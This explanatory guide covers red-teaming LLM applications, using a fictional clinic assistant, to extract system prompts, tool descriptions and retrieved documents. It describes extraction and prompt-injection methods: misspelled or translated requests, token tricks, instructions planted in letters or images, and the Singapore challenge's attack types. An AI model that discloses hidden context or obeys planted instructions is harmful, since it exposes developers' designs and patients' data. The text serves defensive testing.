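# Red-teaming LLM applications to extract the content of their context

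## What does an LLM application add to the model's context, and why can it leak?

A large language model (LLM) writes a reply by continuing a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. An LLM application is a product that uses such a model for tasks such as answering customers or searching a company's files. When the user types a question, the application sends it to the model along with the developer's instructions, descriptions of software the model may call, documents relevant to the question and notes from earlier visits. The question is often the smallest part of this text. All the text the model receives for one reply is its context, and the part the application adds is the injected context.

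Developers usually want to keep at least some of the injected context hidden. Extraction means getting the application to disclose this hidden text, word for word or in substance. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, in this case to learn how much of the hidden text an outsider could recover and what the developer should change.

### How the application assembles one request

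A fictional clinic has a chat assistant on its website. A patient asks it whether she may take her usual tablets before Thursday's blood test. Her question is 50 tokens long, but the application sends the model 3,550 tokens.

| Part of the context | Tokens | Author | Content at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,200 | Developer | Tone, rules for urgent cases, a rule against disclosing these instructions |
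| Tool descriptions | 800 | Developer | How to search for appointments, book them and message staff |
| Retrieved chunks | 4 × 300 = 1,200 | Clinic staff and correspondents | Passages from leaflets, internal procedures and old letters |
| Memory | 300 | The application | Notes on this patient from earlier chats |
| Question | 50 | Patient | The tablets and the blood test |

The patient wrote 1.4% of that. This is her first message, so there is no earlier conversation to include. On later turns, the application also sends the previous messages and replies, because the model keeps nothing between requests.

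The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. Tool descriptions give each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model needs them because it cannot run software itself and can only write a request in an agreed format, which the application then carries out. These descriptions can be revealing. The 332 collected for the tests in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contained web addresses and generated keys.

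An application can join the parts of the context by simple concatenation. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), which tests attacks on document-retrieving applications, concatenates the system instructions, a formatted block of retrieved passages and the user's query. Commercial models add role tags, which mark where the developer's text, the user's turn, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output begins and ends. The tags are also meant to set priorities. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system prompts should outrank user messages, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it. Even with the tags, the model receives the context as one continuous stream of tokens.

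### How retrieval picks the documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts the four chunks into the clinic's request. It searches a collection of 1,000 chunks, called the knowledge base. RAG has a preparatory stage and a stage that runs for every question.

1. The developer splits the documents into chunks, each a stored piece of text that retrieval can return.
2. An embedding model converts every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even when they share few words.
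3. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too.
4. The application scores each chunk against the question. A common score is cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q and d are the two lists of numbers. It is highest when they point in the same direction.
5. The application takes the k chunks with the highest scores, here k = 4, and pastes them into the context.
6. The model answers with those chunks in view.

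The developer decides what counts as a chunk, and that choice affects how much one retrieval can expose. Qi and colleagues tested knowledge bases that keep each record whole, such as an email thread or a medical question with its answer, and others that split long documents into segments or reduce them to linked facts. If the clinic stored each letter as one chunk, a single retrieved chunk would put the entire letter into the context.

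Plain ranking always returns k chunks, even if none are relevant. With k = 4, a question about football still retrieves four chunks from the clinic's knowledge base, and all four go to the model unless the developer sets a minimum score. Similarity scores also don't reflect whether the user has permission to see a chunk. If the application does not filter by user, the search ranks a letter about another patient the same way as a leaflet on fasting and can return either.

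Retrieval limits what a single reply can reveal. Four chunks are 0.4% of the clinic's knowledge base, so an attacker would need at least 250 questions to extract all of it, and more in practice because different questions often retrieve the same chunks. The system prompt has no such protection because all of it is in the context every time.

### Why the model can repeat its context

Repeating the context is a large part of these applications' purpose. To answer the question about the tablets, the model has to copy a drug name and a number of hours exactly from one of the four chunks. Developers train models to follow requests to summarise, translate or quote text in their context. A model uses the same ability to quote the leaflet on fasting as it does to quote the first paragraph of the system prompt.

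Researchers have traced part of a model's ability to repeat text from its context to components called induction heads. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. If the text so far is A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier B, picks up the token that followed it, and makes C more likely as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, what the preceding token was. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model, and larger models use a more complex mechanism based on the same principle. On this account, a leak tends to sustain itself, because once a reply contains the opening words of a hidden instruction, each copied token helps the model locate the next.

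Current models copy text very well. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to return strings of 30 to 3,000 characters exactly, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models returned random letters almost without error. They could not have guessed or memorised these strings, so they must have copied them from the context. They did badly on long runs of a single letter, overshooting or stopping early, because the text just copied no longer shows how much is left to copy. This weakness gives system prompts little protection, since they seldom contain such long runs.

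A model can leak its context without repeating it word for word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies two sets of attention heads in open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. One set copies token by token, and the other copies the meaning of whole words. With its 32 strongest token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. Disabling the meaning-copying heads damaged translation but left verbatim copying intact. The separation was less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9B, and the tasks used word lists and short passages, not system prompts. Still, the result is consistent with a risk that red teams have to plan for, which is that an application may disclose its instructions in paraphrase or translation even if it never repeats them verbatim.

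Tool descriptions may be easier to recover exactly than prose. Liang and colleagues compared the two at similar lengths, between 256 and 1,024 tokens. Short fragments leaked about equally from both, but some tool descriptions leaked in full and word for word, including addresses and keys, while prose instructions almost never did. The team also examined attention in three successful extractions and three failed ones. In the successes, some heads linked each prompt token to the token that followed it in the leaked copy, as the induction account would predict. The attention analysis covered only six cases, and the study used models such as Llama-2-7B that are now old and small, so the results support little more than testing tool descriptions separately.

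### Why a rule against disclosure is not a lock

The clinic's system prompt contains a rule against disclosing its instructions. That rule is also just text in the model's context. It can make a refusal more likely, perhaps much more likely, but it doesn't remove anything from the context. A conventional database checks a user's permissions before it releases a record. Here the application has already put the record in the model's context, and the model may not follow the rule when it responds.

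Role tags are supposed to give the developer's sentences more weight than the user's, and training does teach models to respect them to some degree. To test how strong this effect is, Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a model's internal activations, which role's tags enclosed a passage. The training passages were identical web texts wrapped in different tags, so the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The classifier gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. Style therefore outweighed the tags, and if the same holds for instructions, a user's message that sounds like the developer may gain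 some of the developer's authority.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that no amount of training can close the gap completely. The argument starts from the fact that a token enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. The paper then considers an ideal observer who tries to tell trusted from untrusted text by its representation inside the model. If the text is equally likely to be either, the observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 when their distributions do not overlap. At TV = 0.9, the observer is still wrong 5% of the time.

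The overlap is certain for single tokens at the input, since "the" and "you" occur in everybody's writing. For the deeper layers, where a representation also reflects position and surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. This is the weakest step, because a well-trained model would draw the distinction in those layers. The theorem covers refusals, so it is relevant to a rule against disclosure, but it shows only that a perfect guarantee is impossible. It doesn't give a failure rate, and it exempts designs in which software outside the model makes the decision.

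Practitioners have reached much the same view without the mathematics. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that marking some text as data and training models to favour instructions both impose a distinction between data and instructions that the technology does not make. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. It seems right to treat the clinic's rule the same way. The rule is worth having and testing, but the developer should not rely on it to protect anything whose disclosure would be a disaster.

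### How extraction differs from neighbouring attacks

The terms for these attacks overlap heavily. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups copying a model's behaviour, recovering its training data and stealing prompts under "model extraction", although these have different targets and remedies. Five attacks are worth distinguishing.

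| Attack | What the attacker is after | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The injected context, or the stores that feed it | The rules for urgent cases |
| Jailbreaking | Output that the model's restrictions forbid | Advice on getting opioids without a prescription |
| Prompt injection | A model that follows the attacker's instructions | A letter containing an order makes the assistant cancel a booking |
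| Training-data extraction | Text the model memorised in training | A stranger's email address from an old web page |
| Model copying | An imitation of the model, or its parameters | Thousands of answers collected to train a cheaper rival |

Extraction is an attacker's goal, and prompt injection is one technique for achieving it. An attacker can also extract text by asking an innocent-looking question that overrides no instruction. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists some techniques several times because the same technique can serve different goals.

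Training-data extraction is the easiest to confuse with extraction from the context, because in both cases the reply contains text the user never supplied. A red team can tell them apart by changing the hidden text and asking again. If the disclosed text changes too, it came from the context. The fix depends on the source, because the clinic's developer can quickly edit a system prompt but cannot remove a memorised address from another company's model.

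### Who attacks, and what they want from the clinic

Anyone who can open the chat is a potential attacker. An ordinary user can send questions and read replies, which NIST calls query access. Some users are just curious. A competitor would want the 2,000 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions, which amount to the assistant's design. A patient who learned the rules for urgent cases could describe symptoms that match them and get an earlier appointment. Such leaks are common enough that Liang and colleagues could cite up to 150 leaked custom versions of ChatGPT in 2024. With more time, a competitor could also collect the clinic's internal procedures from the knowledge base, four chunks at a time.

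A user who wants other people's data has the same access and may be a real patient with a real account. The main targets are the old letters in the knowledge base and any appointment details the tools will return for the wrong person. The system prompt is useful mainly as a guide to what else exists. The 300 tokens of memory concern the patient who is chatting, so showing them to her may be harmless or even something she is entitled to. But if a fault in the application loads another patient's notes, showing them is a breach.

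The remaining attacker is an outsider who never opens the chat but plants text that the application will later read. For instance, the outsider might hide instructions in a referral letter that the clinic adds to its knowledge base. NIST classes this ability to plant text as resource control. When the application retrieves the letter for a patient, the instructions enter the same context as the text the outsider wants: the patient's question, her memory notes and the other three chunks. The reply appears on the patient's screen, so the outsider also needs an exfiltration channel, a route by which the text gets out, such as a link or the assistant's own messaging tool.

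## How is an extraction exercise set up and run?

The clinic's red team can pose as a curious patient, as a patient looking for other people's letters, or as an outsider who plants a document. In each case, most of the work comes before the first query. The team needs written permission, a copy of the application filled with made-up patients, and a marked string in every part of the context so it can recognise a leak. It also has to decide how many questions to send, how often to repeat each one, what to record and when to stop.

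### Written permission

An authorised red team and a hostile competitor may send the same messages, but sending them without permission can lead to a lawsuit, as it has in the US.

OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical research, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway and its chief medical officer of dozens of prompt injection attacks aimed at the chatbot's system prompt. Some of the quoted messages added a request for the prompt to an ordinary question about a drug. Others misspelled the key word or asked for the answer in French. OpenEvidence also alleged that the officer, who lives in Montreal, had registered with the provider number of a medical professional in Florida. Its claims included theft of trade secrets,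 breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Pathway Medical said the core allegations concerned a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot kept answering that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway pointed out that OpenEvidence never alleged that anyone had obtained any part of the prompt. OpenEvidence had conceded in its complaint that what Pathway obtained "remains unclear". Pathway also argued that the hacking law does not cover public websites, and that OpenEvidence's own staff had opened accounts on Pathway's product with invalid provider numbers.

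OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway. It kept the right to refile and planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Manganis (2026), in *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, reports that all three companies told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had a settlement in principle. Five days later, Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled. OpenEvidence had settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, a year earlier (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). None of these disputes produced a verdict on whether asking a public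 chatbot for its system prompt is illegal.

A red team should get written permission before it starts, to reduce the risk of a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a plaintiff has to show, including that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Written permission addresses authorisation if it comes from someone entitled to give it. The clinic can let a team attack its own assistant, but it can't give permission on behalf of the company that hosts the model or the one that runs its appointment software, so the team has to check their terms too.

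The document should name the application, accounts, dates and permitted techniques, and state what the team must do if it finds a real person's data. Competitions need similar rules. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held a competition in January 2026 to extract secrets from simulated applications. The organisers banned brute force and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system, and told testers how far they could use AI tools, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026).

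### Who plays the attacker

The choice of attacker determines what access the team gets. To imitate a patient, the team needs only a patient's account, which makes the test black-box. To imitate the outsider with the referral letter, it also needs a way to add a document to the knowledge base. The clinic should run these as separate tests, because a leak that requires a planted letter calls for a different fix from one that any patient can cause with a question.

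The people who write the attacks shouldn't know the hidden text. An attacker who has read the rules for urgent cases can ask leading questions until the model agrees, and then count the agreement as a leak. A separate colleague can keep the original text and score the results.

The clinic can use its own staff, invite outsiders to compete, or run an automated scanner, which sends many attack prompts and checks the replies for leaks.

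| | In-house team | Competition | Automated scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Knows which leaks would hurt the clinic | Brings many people, languages and ideas | Sends thousands of queries in the same way each time |
| Main weakness | Tends to share the developer's assumptions | Testers pursue the prize, and the event is hard to repeat | Misses any leak that its detector cannot recognise |
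| Best use | Other patients' data, tools and planted documents | New languages and unfamiliar tricks | Repeated runs, and retests after every change |

These trade-offs are inferred from how each kind of testing works, not from a trial of all three on one application. They suggest combining the methods. A person is much more likely than a scanner to try asking for tomorrow's appointments in the voice of a worried relative, and the scanner can then repeat a promising prompt 50 times, which a person would do slowly and badly. A small clinic probably doesn't need a competition, but it could still ask a few Polish or Urdu speakers to attack the assistant if its patients use those languages.

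### A test copy with marked text

The team tests a copy of the assistant that has the same model version, system prompt, tools, filters and settings, but invented patients and a dummy appointment diary. Testing the live assistant would create some of the harms the exercise is meant to prevent. A successful attack would show the tester a real patient's letter or cancel a real booking, and a planted document would stay in the knowledge base for the next patient to retrieve.

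The invented data has to resemble the real data closely enough for retrieval to work normally. If the test copy held only 50 chunks instead of 1,000, 13 well-chosen questions could expose all of them, while the real collection would take at least 250. The invented letters should also match the real ones in length and vocabulary, and they should include near-duplicates, since those compete for the same four places in the search results.

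The team then plants canaries, unique made-up strings that show where a leak came from. It puts a different one in the system prompt, in each tool description, in each test patient's memory and in a sample of chunks. Three are useful in a long system prompt, one near the beginning, one in the middle and one at the end. If only the first turns up in a reply, the model probably stopped early or a filter cut the reply off.

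Canaries matter because a model can invent. Asked for its instructions, an assistant may produce a plausible page about being polite and recommending a doctor that has nothing to do with the actual system prompt. An outsider often can't tell the difference. The red team can, because the invented page will not contain a string that exists nowhere else. Canaries therefore give the exercise its ground truth, along with an exact copy of everything the application put into the context for each query. (Some developers keep them in the live product as an alarm.)

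A random code is a good sign of word-for-word copying, but a paraphrase will usually leave it out. To detect paraphrasing, the team can plant a canary fact, such as a fictional Dr Ostrevik who approves urgent appointments only until 10:40. A summary or translation may well include the name or the time even when it shares no sentence with the original.

A search for exact strings can miss hints that make a secret easy to guess, as an exchange from the Singapore competition shows. The hidden password was "sunflower". When a tester asked in English for hints, the application described it as something a gardener might cultivate, linked to vibrant growth and beauty. IMDA recorded no leak, which is correct if only exact disclosure counts, but most people could guess the password in a few tries.

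### How many questions, and how often

A query budget should cover both what a real attacker could send and what the team needs for a reliable result. At the clinic, a reasonable plan might be 3,000 messages. The team would use 1,000 on the system prompt and tool descriptions, running 20 different prompts 50 times each. Another 1,000, four times the theoretical minimum, would go to the knowledge base. The last 1,000 would be split evenly between other patients' data and planted letters. At 3,550 tokens per message, the total would be about 10.7 million input tokens, or more if the team holds long conversations.

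Whether 3,000 messages is realistic for an attacker depends on the application's limits. If each account can send 30 messages a day, an attacker needs 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. The team should report which message produced each leak, so the clinic can see which leaks a tighter limit would have prevented.

Testers run each of the 20 prompts 50 times because a model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and the hidden text on the next. Suppose a prompt leaks 2% of the time. A team that tried it once would have a 98% chance of seeing no leak and calling the prompt harmless. In 50 independent tries, the chance of seeing at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

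| Leak rate per try | At least one leak in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 53% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

The same arithmetic applies to 50 strangers who each try the prompt once, so even a low leak rate is still a risk for a popular application. Even if a prompt fails 50 times in a row, its true leak rate could be almost 6%, since a prompt with that rate has a 5% chance of failing all 50 times.

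The formula assumes that the tries are independent. Each one therefore has to start in a new conversation, because an earlier refusal or partial leak would otherwise stay in the context and influence the next reply. The team should also check that the application isn't returning a stored answer to a repeated question, because 50 copies of the same stored answer count as only one try.

### Logs and a stopping rule

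Pathway complained that OpenEvidence had quoted the queries but left out the chatbot's replies, which would have done much to settle what leaked. A red team can avoid that argument by keeping full logs. For every message, the logs should include the time, the account, the model version and its settings, the complete context including the retrieved chunks, the raw reply, any tool calls and whatever the filters did. The raw reply matters because a filter may hide text that the model disclosed, and a later change to the filter could expose it.

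It is easy to forget to log the retrieved chunks. If a reply contains nothing from a patient's letter, the team needs them to tell whether the model withheld the letter or never received it. If the search had returned only four leaflets, the clinic would be wrong to conclude that its rule against disclosure had worked.

A stopping rule protects the results and the patients. The team can decide to stop when the budget runs out or when 200 consecutive questions bring up no new chunk. It should stop at once if real personal data appears in the test copy, since that means someone has connected the wrong database. It is better to finish all 50 runs of each prompt, even after a leak, because stopping at the first leak inflates the measured leak rate. If a prompt with a true rate of 2% happens to leak on the third try and the tester moves on, the recorded rate is one in three, or 33%.

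### The Singapore Challenge

IMDA ran the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge as an in-person event from 19 to 21 January 2026 and published its report in June. The report gives a total of more than 80 testers but lists only 68 by name. They came from partner institutes in 14 Asia-Pacific countries, which each had five places. Their backgrounds ranged from cybersecurity to linguistics and sociology. All of them first received training in attack techniques and in how LLM applications work, and practised on a sample application.

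The competition lasted three hours. Testers attacked seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in a language of their country, such as Khmer, Thai or Japanese. Each application held a hidden flag, a secret string much like a canary, which the tester had to submit to score. Every tester had different flags, so nobody could win by copying an answer. A correct flag proved that the attack had worked and that the model had not made up the string.

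IMDA's annex on the seven applications shows that much of what the testers did was extraction only in a loose sense. Two of the applications used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools.

| Application | Difficulty | What it did | What a successful attack achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyGPT | Easy | Chatted, with no meaningful safeguards | Disclosure of a phrase in the system prompt |
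| GPT101 | Easy | Guarded a password with strict rules, a keyword filter and a guard model | Disclosure of the password, usually in altered form |
| Vending Machine | Easy | Sold drinks through MCP tools | A purchase that the tester could not afford |
| AI-Coder | Medium | Wrote and ran code in an isolated environment | Access to a file outside that environment |
| AI-Researcher | Medium | Fetched and summarised web pages | Credentials from an internal cloud service |
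| Genie-MCP | Hard | Managed files, with limits on folders, commands and words | The contents of a restricted file |
| AIAP | Hard | Processed images of invoices | A changed payment account, through an instruction hidden in the image |

Only BabyGPT and GPT101 kept the secret in the model's context from the start. In AI-Coder, AI-Researcher and Genie-MCP, testers used the model to reach text stored elsewhere, through ordinary software faults such as a missing check on web addresses. In Vending Machine and AIAP, they succeeded by getting the application to take an action. One tester announced a 90% discount, and the assistant acted on this claim and dispensed the drink, which earned the tester the flag. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't measure how readily a model repeats its instructions.

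The scoring also shaped what people tried. The first person to solve an easy application earned 450 points, against 500 for a hard one, and the value fell as others solved it. The difference was so small that a sensible competitor would rush through the easy ones. Finding a second route to the same secret earned no points, although a developer would want to know about it. Everyone captured at least one flag in each language, and six people captured all 14.

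IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated what share of attempts succeeded.

| Type of attack | What the tester exploited | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry | Uneven recognition of intent across languages and phrasings | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Token sensitivity | Spelling, encoding and formatting that change how text breaks into tokens | 21.59% | 52.54% |
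| Social and cultural bypasses | Politeness, authority and local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Instructional displacement | A technical or procedural task wrapped around the request | 46.28% | 47.25% |

The large gap was in token sensitivity, where regional-language attempts succeeded more than twice as often as English ones. Testers also reported that such tricks were much easier in their own languages. Success rates for instructional displacement differed by only one percentage point. Social and cultural bypasses did better in English, by 11 points. IMDA doesn't explain this reversal. One possible reason is that the English attacks mostly imitated administrative commands in formal language, while the regional ones drew on local authority and social situations.

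Even in English, nearly half of the linguistic attacks succeeded, although IMDA says the applications could "effectively identify the underlying intent" of these attacks.

The comparison between languages is also imprecise, even though the figures are given to two decimal places. IMDA doesn't report the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 11 points is larger than chance would produce. The regional figures are averages across countries, in which a country with few attempts may count as much as one with many. The testers attacked the same applications in both languages, so a trick they learned in one could help them in the other. IMDA also assigned each country one of two models based on language support, which mixes the effect of the language with that of the model.

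Vietnamese testers finished their easy applications within 30 minutes but had no comparable success with Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean testers did better with colloquial Malay than with formal Malay translated from English. A red team that only translated its English prompts would probably have missed this difference.

IMDA's most striking example is a bland question about whether the application knew things the tester didn't. It drew out the secret on the first attempt in Khmer but took 58 attempts in English. If the question were equally likely to work in both languages, the chance of it succeeding at once in Khmer and needing at least 58 tries in English would be at most about 0.6%. But IMDA had several hundred pairs of testers and applications to choose from, and a few contrasts this large could arise by luck among so many, so the example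 is weaker evidence of a problem in Khmer than it looks. Fifty new runs in each language would have settled whether the difference was real.

The same doubt applies to a second Khmer example. A tester asked BabyGPT that question twice, with a different flag hidden each time, and only the second flag leaked. IMDA suggests that the second flag's unfamiliar characters broke into irregular tokens and weakened the instruction to keep them secret. That may be right, but with only one reported reply for each flag, ordinary randomness explains the result just as well. IMDA also warns developers not to treat a single refusal as proof of security.

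Both models in the Challenge were variants of Google's Gemma with about 27 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial assistant in 2026. BabyGPT was also unusually easy to attack. A Japanese tester extracted its system prompt, which included a statement that security was not a concern and that users could be trusted completely. The success rates therefore don't apply to a well-defended product on a stronger model.

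The secrets were short, too. GPT101's sample password was a single word, and the BabyGPT flags that IMDA prints are roughly 100 random characters long. A tester won by extracting one of these secrets, even without the rest of the prompt, whereas a competitor would want all 1,200 tokens of the clinic's system prompt.

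## How is the amount extracted measured?

Testers in the Singapore competition either submitted the right flag or didn't, but a system prompt can leak partially or in altered form. A reply might contain half of a 1,200-token prompt, a French translation of it, or a summary that reverses one rule. Every score that red teams use handles some of these cases badly, so the same reply can count as a serious leak under one score and as almost nothing under another.

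### Exact match

Exact match is 1 if the protected string appears in the reply character for character, and 0 otherwise. Averaging it over repeated runs gives a leak rate, so a canary that appears in 12 of 50 runs has a rate of 24%. Exact match is the right score for canaries, passwords and keys.

Exact matching is too strict for a whole system prompt, because one changed comma turns a complete leak into a 0. A team can instead split the prompt into sentences and count the share that appear in the reply. If the clinic's prompt has 60 sentences and a reply contains 45 of them, the score is 75%. Testers should first remove differences in capitals and spacing, and decode any reply encoded in a format such as Base64. Even then, a translation, a paraphrase or a set of hints like those for "sunflower" scores 0.

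### Word overlap

ROUGE-L gives credit for partial copying. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose that series has L words, the original has m and the extracted text has n.

- Recall = L / m, the share of the original that the attacker recovered.
- Precision = L / n, the share of the extracted text that matches the original.
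- ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n), which combines the two. Papers often multiply it by 100.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ROUGE-L scores are badly misleading. The original sentence tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise scheduled events. One supposed extraction keeps nearly all the wording but tells the agent to refuse all three tasks. If "user's" counts as two words, the original has 22 words, the reversal has 28, and they share 21 in order, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 21 / (22 + 28), or 84.00 out of 100. Another extraction keeps the meaning but rearranges it as a tagged outline and replaces "upcoming meetings" with "future appointments". It scores 27.27.

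| Score | What it compares | Reversed meaning | Faithful outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of consecutive words | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of words in the same order | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | Words, including stems and synonyms | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of individual tokens | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The reversal scores higher than the outline on all four metrics. The reversal is artificial, since a model that copies 21 of 22 words will seldom reverse the sentence's meaning. The outline's low score matters more in practice, because a developer who relied on ROUGE-L would conclude that little had leaked.

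ROUGE-L also depends on how much else the reply contains. If the clinic's assistant recites its entire prompt and adds 1,200 words of chat, recall is 100% but ROUGE-L is only about 67. If it recites the first tenth and stops, precision is 100% and ROUGE-L is about 18. Recall is closer to what the clinic wants to know, but a very long reply can raise it by chance, because words like "the" and "and" will match between any two long texts. It makes sense to report recall and precision separately.

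### Embedding similarity

A team can also compute the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and extracted text, the same calculation that retrieval uses to rank chunks. This counts paraphrases and, if the embedding model is multilingual, translations.

Any text on the right subject gets a high similarity score. When Li and colleagues tested attacks on MobileAgent, which operates a phone, five existing attacks recovered none of the prompt's key terms but still scored between 53.56 and 74.38. In a test on a chatbot for managing warehouse stock, one attack got back an empty stock report, with "N/A" in most of its fields and a note that the bot had no information to give. That report scored 82.91, close to the 85.24 for the team's own attack, which recovered the bot's functions, decision steps and reply format. The empty report did reveal the reply format, but most people would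 consider it a smaller leak.

An embedding score therefore needs a baseline. The clinic's team could write a few system prompts for imaginary clinics and score them against the clinic's real prompt. If they average 70, an extraction that scores 74 has probably revealed little beyond the fact that the assistant works for a clinic.

### Structural keywords

Li and colleagues respond to these problems with structural keyword matching. It has two steps.

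1. A language model reads the original prompt and lists its keywords: the assistant's name and role, its specialist terms and defined rules, and the names of its functions, parameters and default values. Li and colleagues tell the model to leave out stylistic words such as "carefully" and to merge duplicates.
2. The score is the share of those keywords that the extracted text contains. If the list has 20 keywords and the extraction contains 9, the score is 45%.

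This measure clearly distinguishes the two leaks from the stock bot, scoring the empty report at 42.85% and the reconstruction at 100%. It also suits tool descriptions, because attackers often need the function and parameter names.

But the measure is only recall, so invented content doesn't lower the score. The reconstruction that scored 100% also included instructions to consider supplier reliability, stock rotation and regulatory compliance, none of which the real prompt mentions. The measure also doesn't reliably detect a reversed rule. If the keywords for the calendar sentence were "calendar", "upcoming meetings" and "scheduled events", a literal search would find all three in the reversed version and only "calendar" in the faithful outline. Li and colleagues say the outline shares more keywords with the original, which seems to be true only if synonyms count.

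The keyword list can also vary, because a model writes it. Three of the attacks on the stock bot scored 7.14%, 42.85% and 16.28%. The first two scores fit a list of 14 keywords, but the simplest fraction that gives 16.28% is 7 out of 43, which suggests that the list changed between attacks. A team that uses this measure should generate the list once, check it by hand and keep it for every attack.

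Another way to catch reversed or invented rules is to run the extracted prompt. Li and colleagues ask a model ten general questions, once with the original prompt and once with the extracted one, and compare the answers. The questions are deliberately generic, such as what the assistant's role is, so they may not test an unusual rule. A better test for the clinic would be to describe symptoms that should trigger its urgent-case rules and check whether the model offers the same appointment with both prompts.

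### Judging by a model

Researchers can also use a language model to judge whether a reply discloses anything, or to compare the reply with the original and judge how much it discloses. Qi and colleagues use a model judge to separate informative replies from refusals and non-answers.

A judge can handle cases that the formulas get wrong. If the assistant says that urgent requests have to reach a certain doctor by mid-morning, exact match gives 0 because the reply doesn't name Dr Ostrevik or the 10:40 limit. A judge given the original rule can recognise this as a partial leak. It can also recognise that "must refuse to access" is the opposite of "should access".

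However, nobody can check a judge's verdict by arithmetic. The same reply may get different verdicts on different runs, and a judge that never sees the original can easily accept a fluent invention. The judge might also follow the instructions in a leaked system prompt. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) faced this risk in *AISPA*, an audit of 88 leaked system prompts, when they had a model label the instructions in each prompt. They told the model to treat everything in the prompt as text to analyse, and human reviewers then accepted, changed or rejected its labels. An extraction team should take the same precautions, and have people score perhaps 100 replies to see how often the judge agrees with them.

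### Measuring a leak from the knowledge base

A chunk of a knowledge base leaks only if the search retrieves it and the model reproduces it. Qi and colleagues score these two stages separately and then together. In their formulas, the target is the set of chunks the attacker wants, which may be the entire knowledge base, and N is the total number of chunks retrieved over all queries, counting repeats.

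- Retrieval effectiveness = distinct target chunks retrieved / N.
- Reproduction effectiveness = sum of the similarity scores between replies and retrieved chunks / N.
- Combined effectiveness = distinct target chunks that the search retrieved and the model reproduced with a similarity above a set threshold / N.
- Attack success rate = successful queries / all queries.

They calculate similarity once with ROUGE-L, to detect copying, and once with embeddings, to detect paraphrase. A refusal counts as 0.

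Suppose the clinic's red team sends 50 queries. Each retrieves four chunks, so N is 200, but only 120 of them are distinct. The similarity scores average 0.70, and the model reproduces 80 of the 120 distinct chunks above the threshold. The target is the whole knowledge base of 1,000 chunks.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval effectiveness | 120 / 200 | 0.60 |
| Reproduction effectiveness | 140 / 200 | 0.70 |
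| Combined effectiveness | 80 / 200 | 0.40 |
| Coverage of the knowledge base by retrieval | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |
| Coverage of the knowledge base in replies | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
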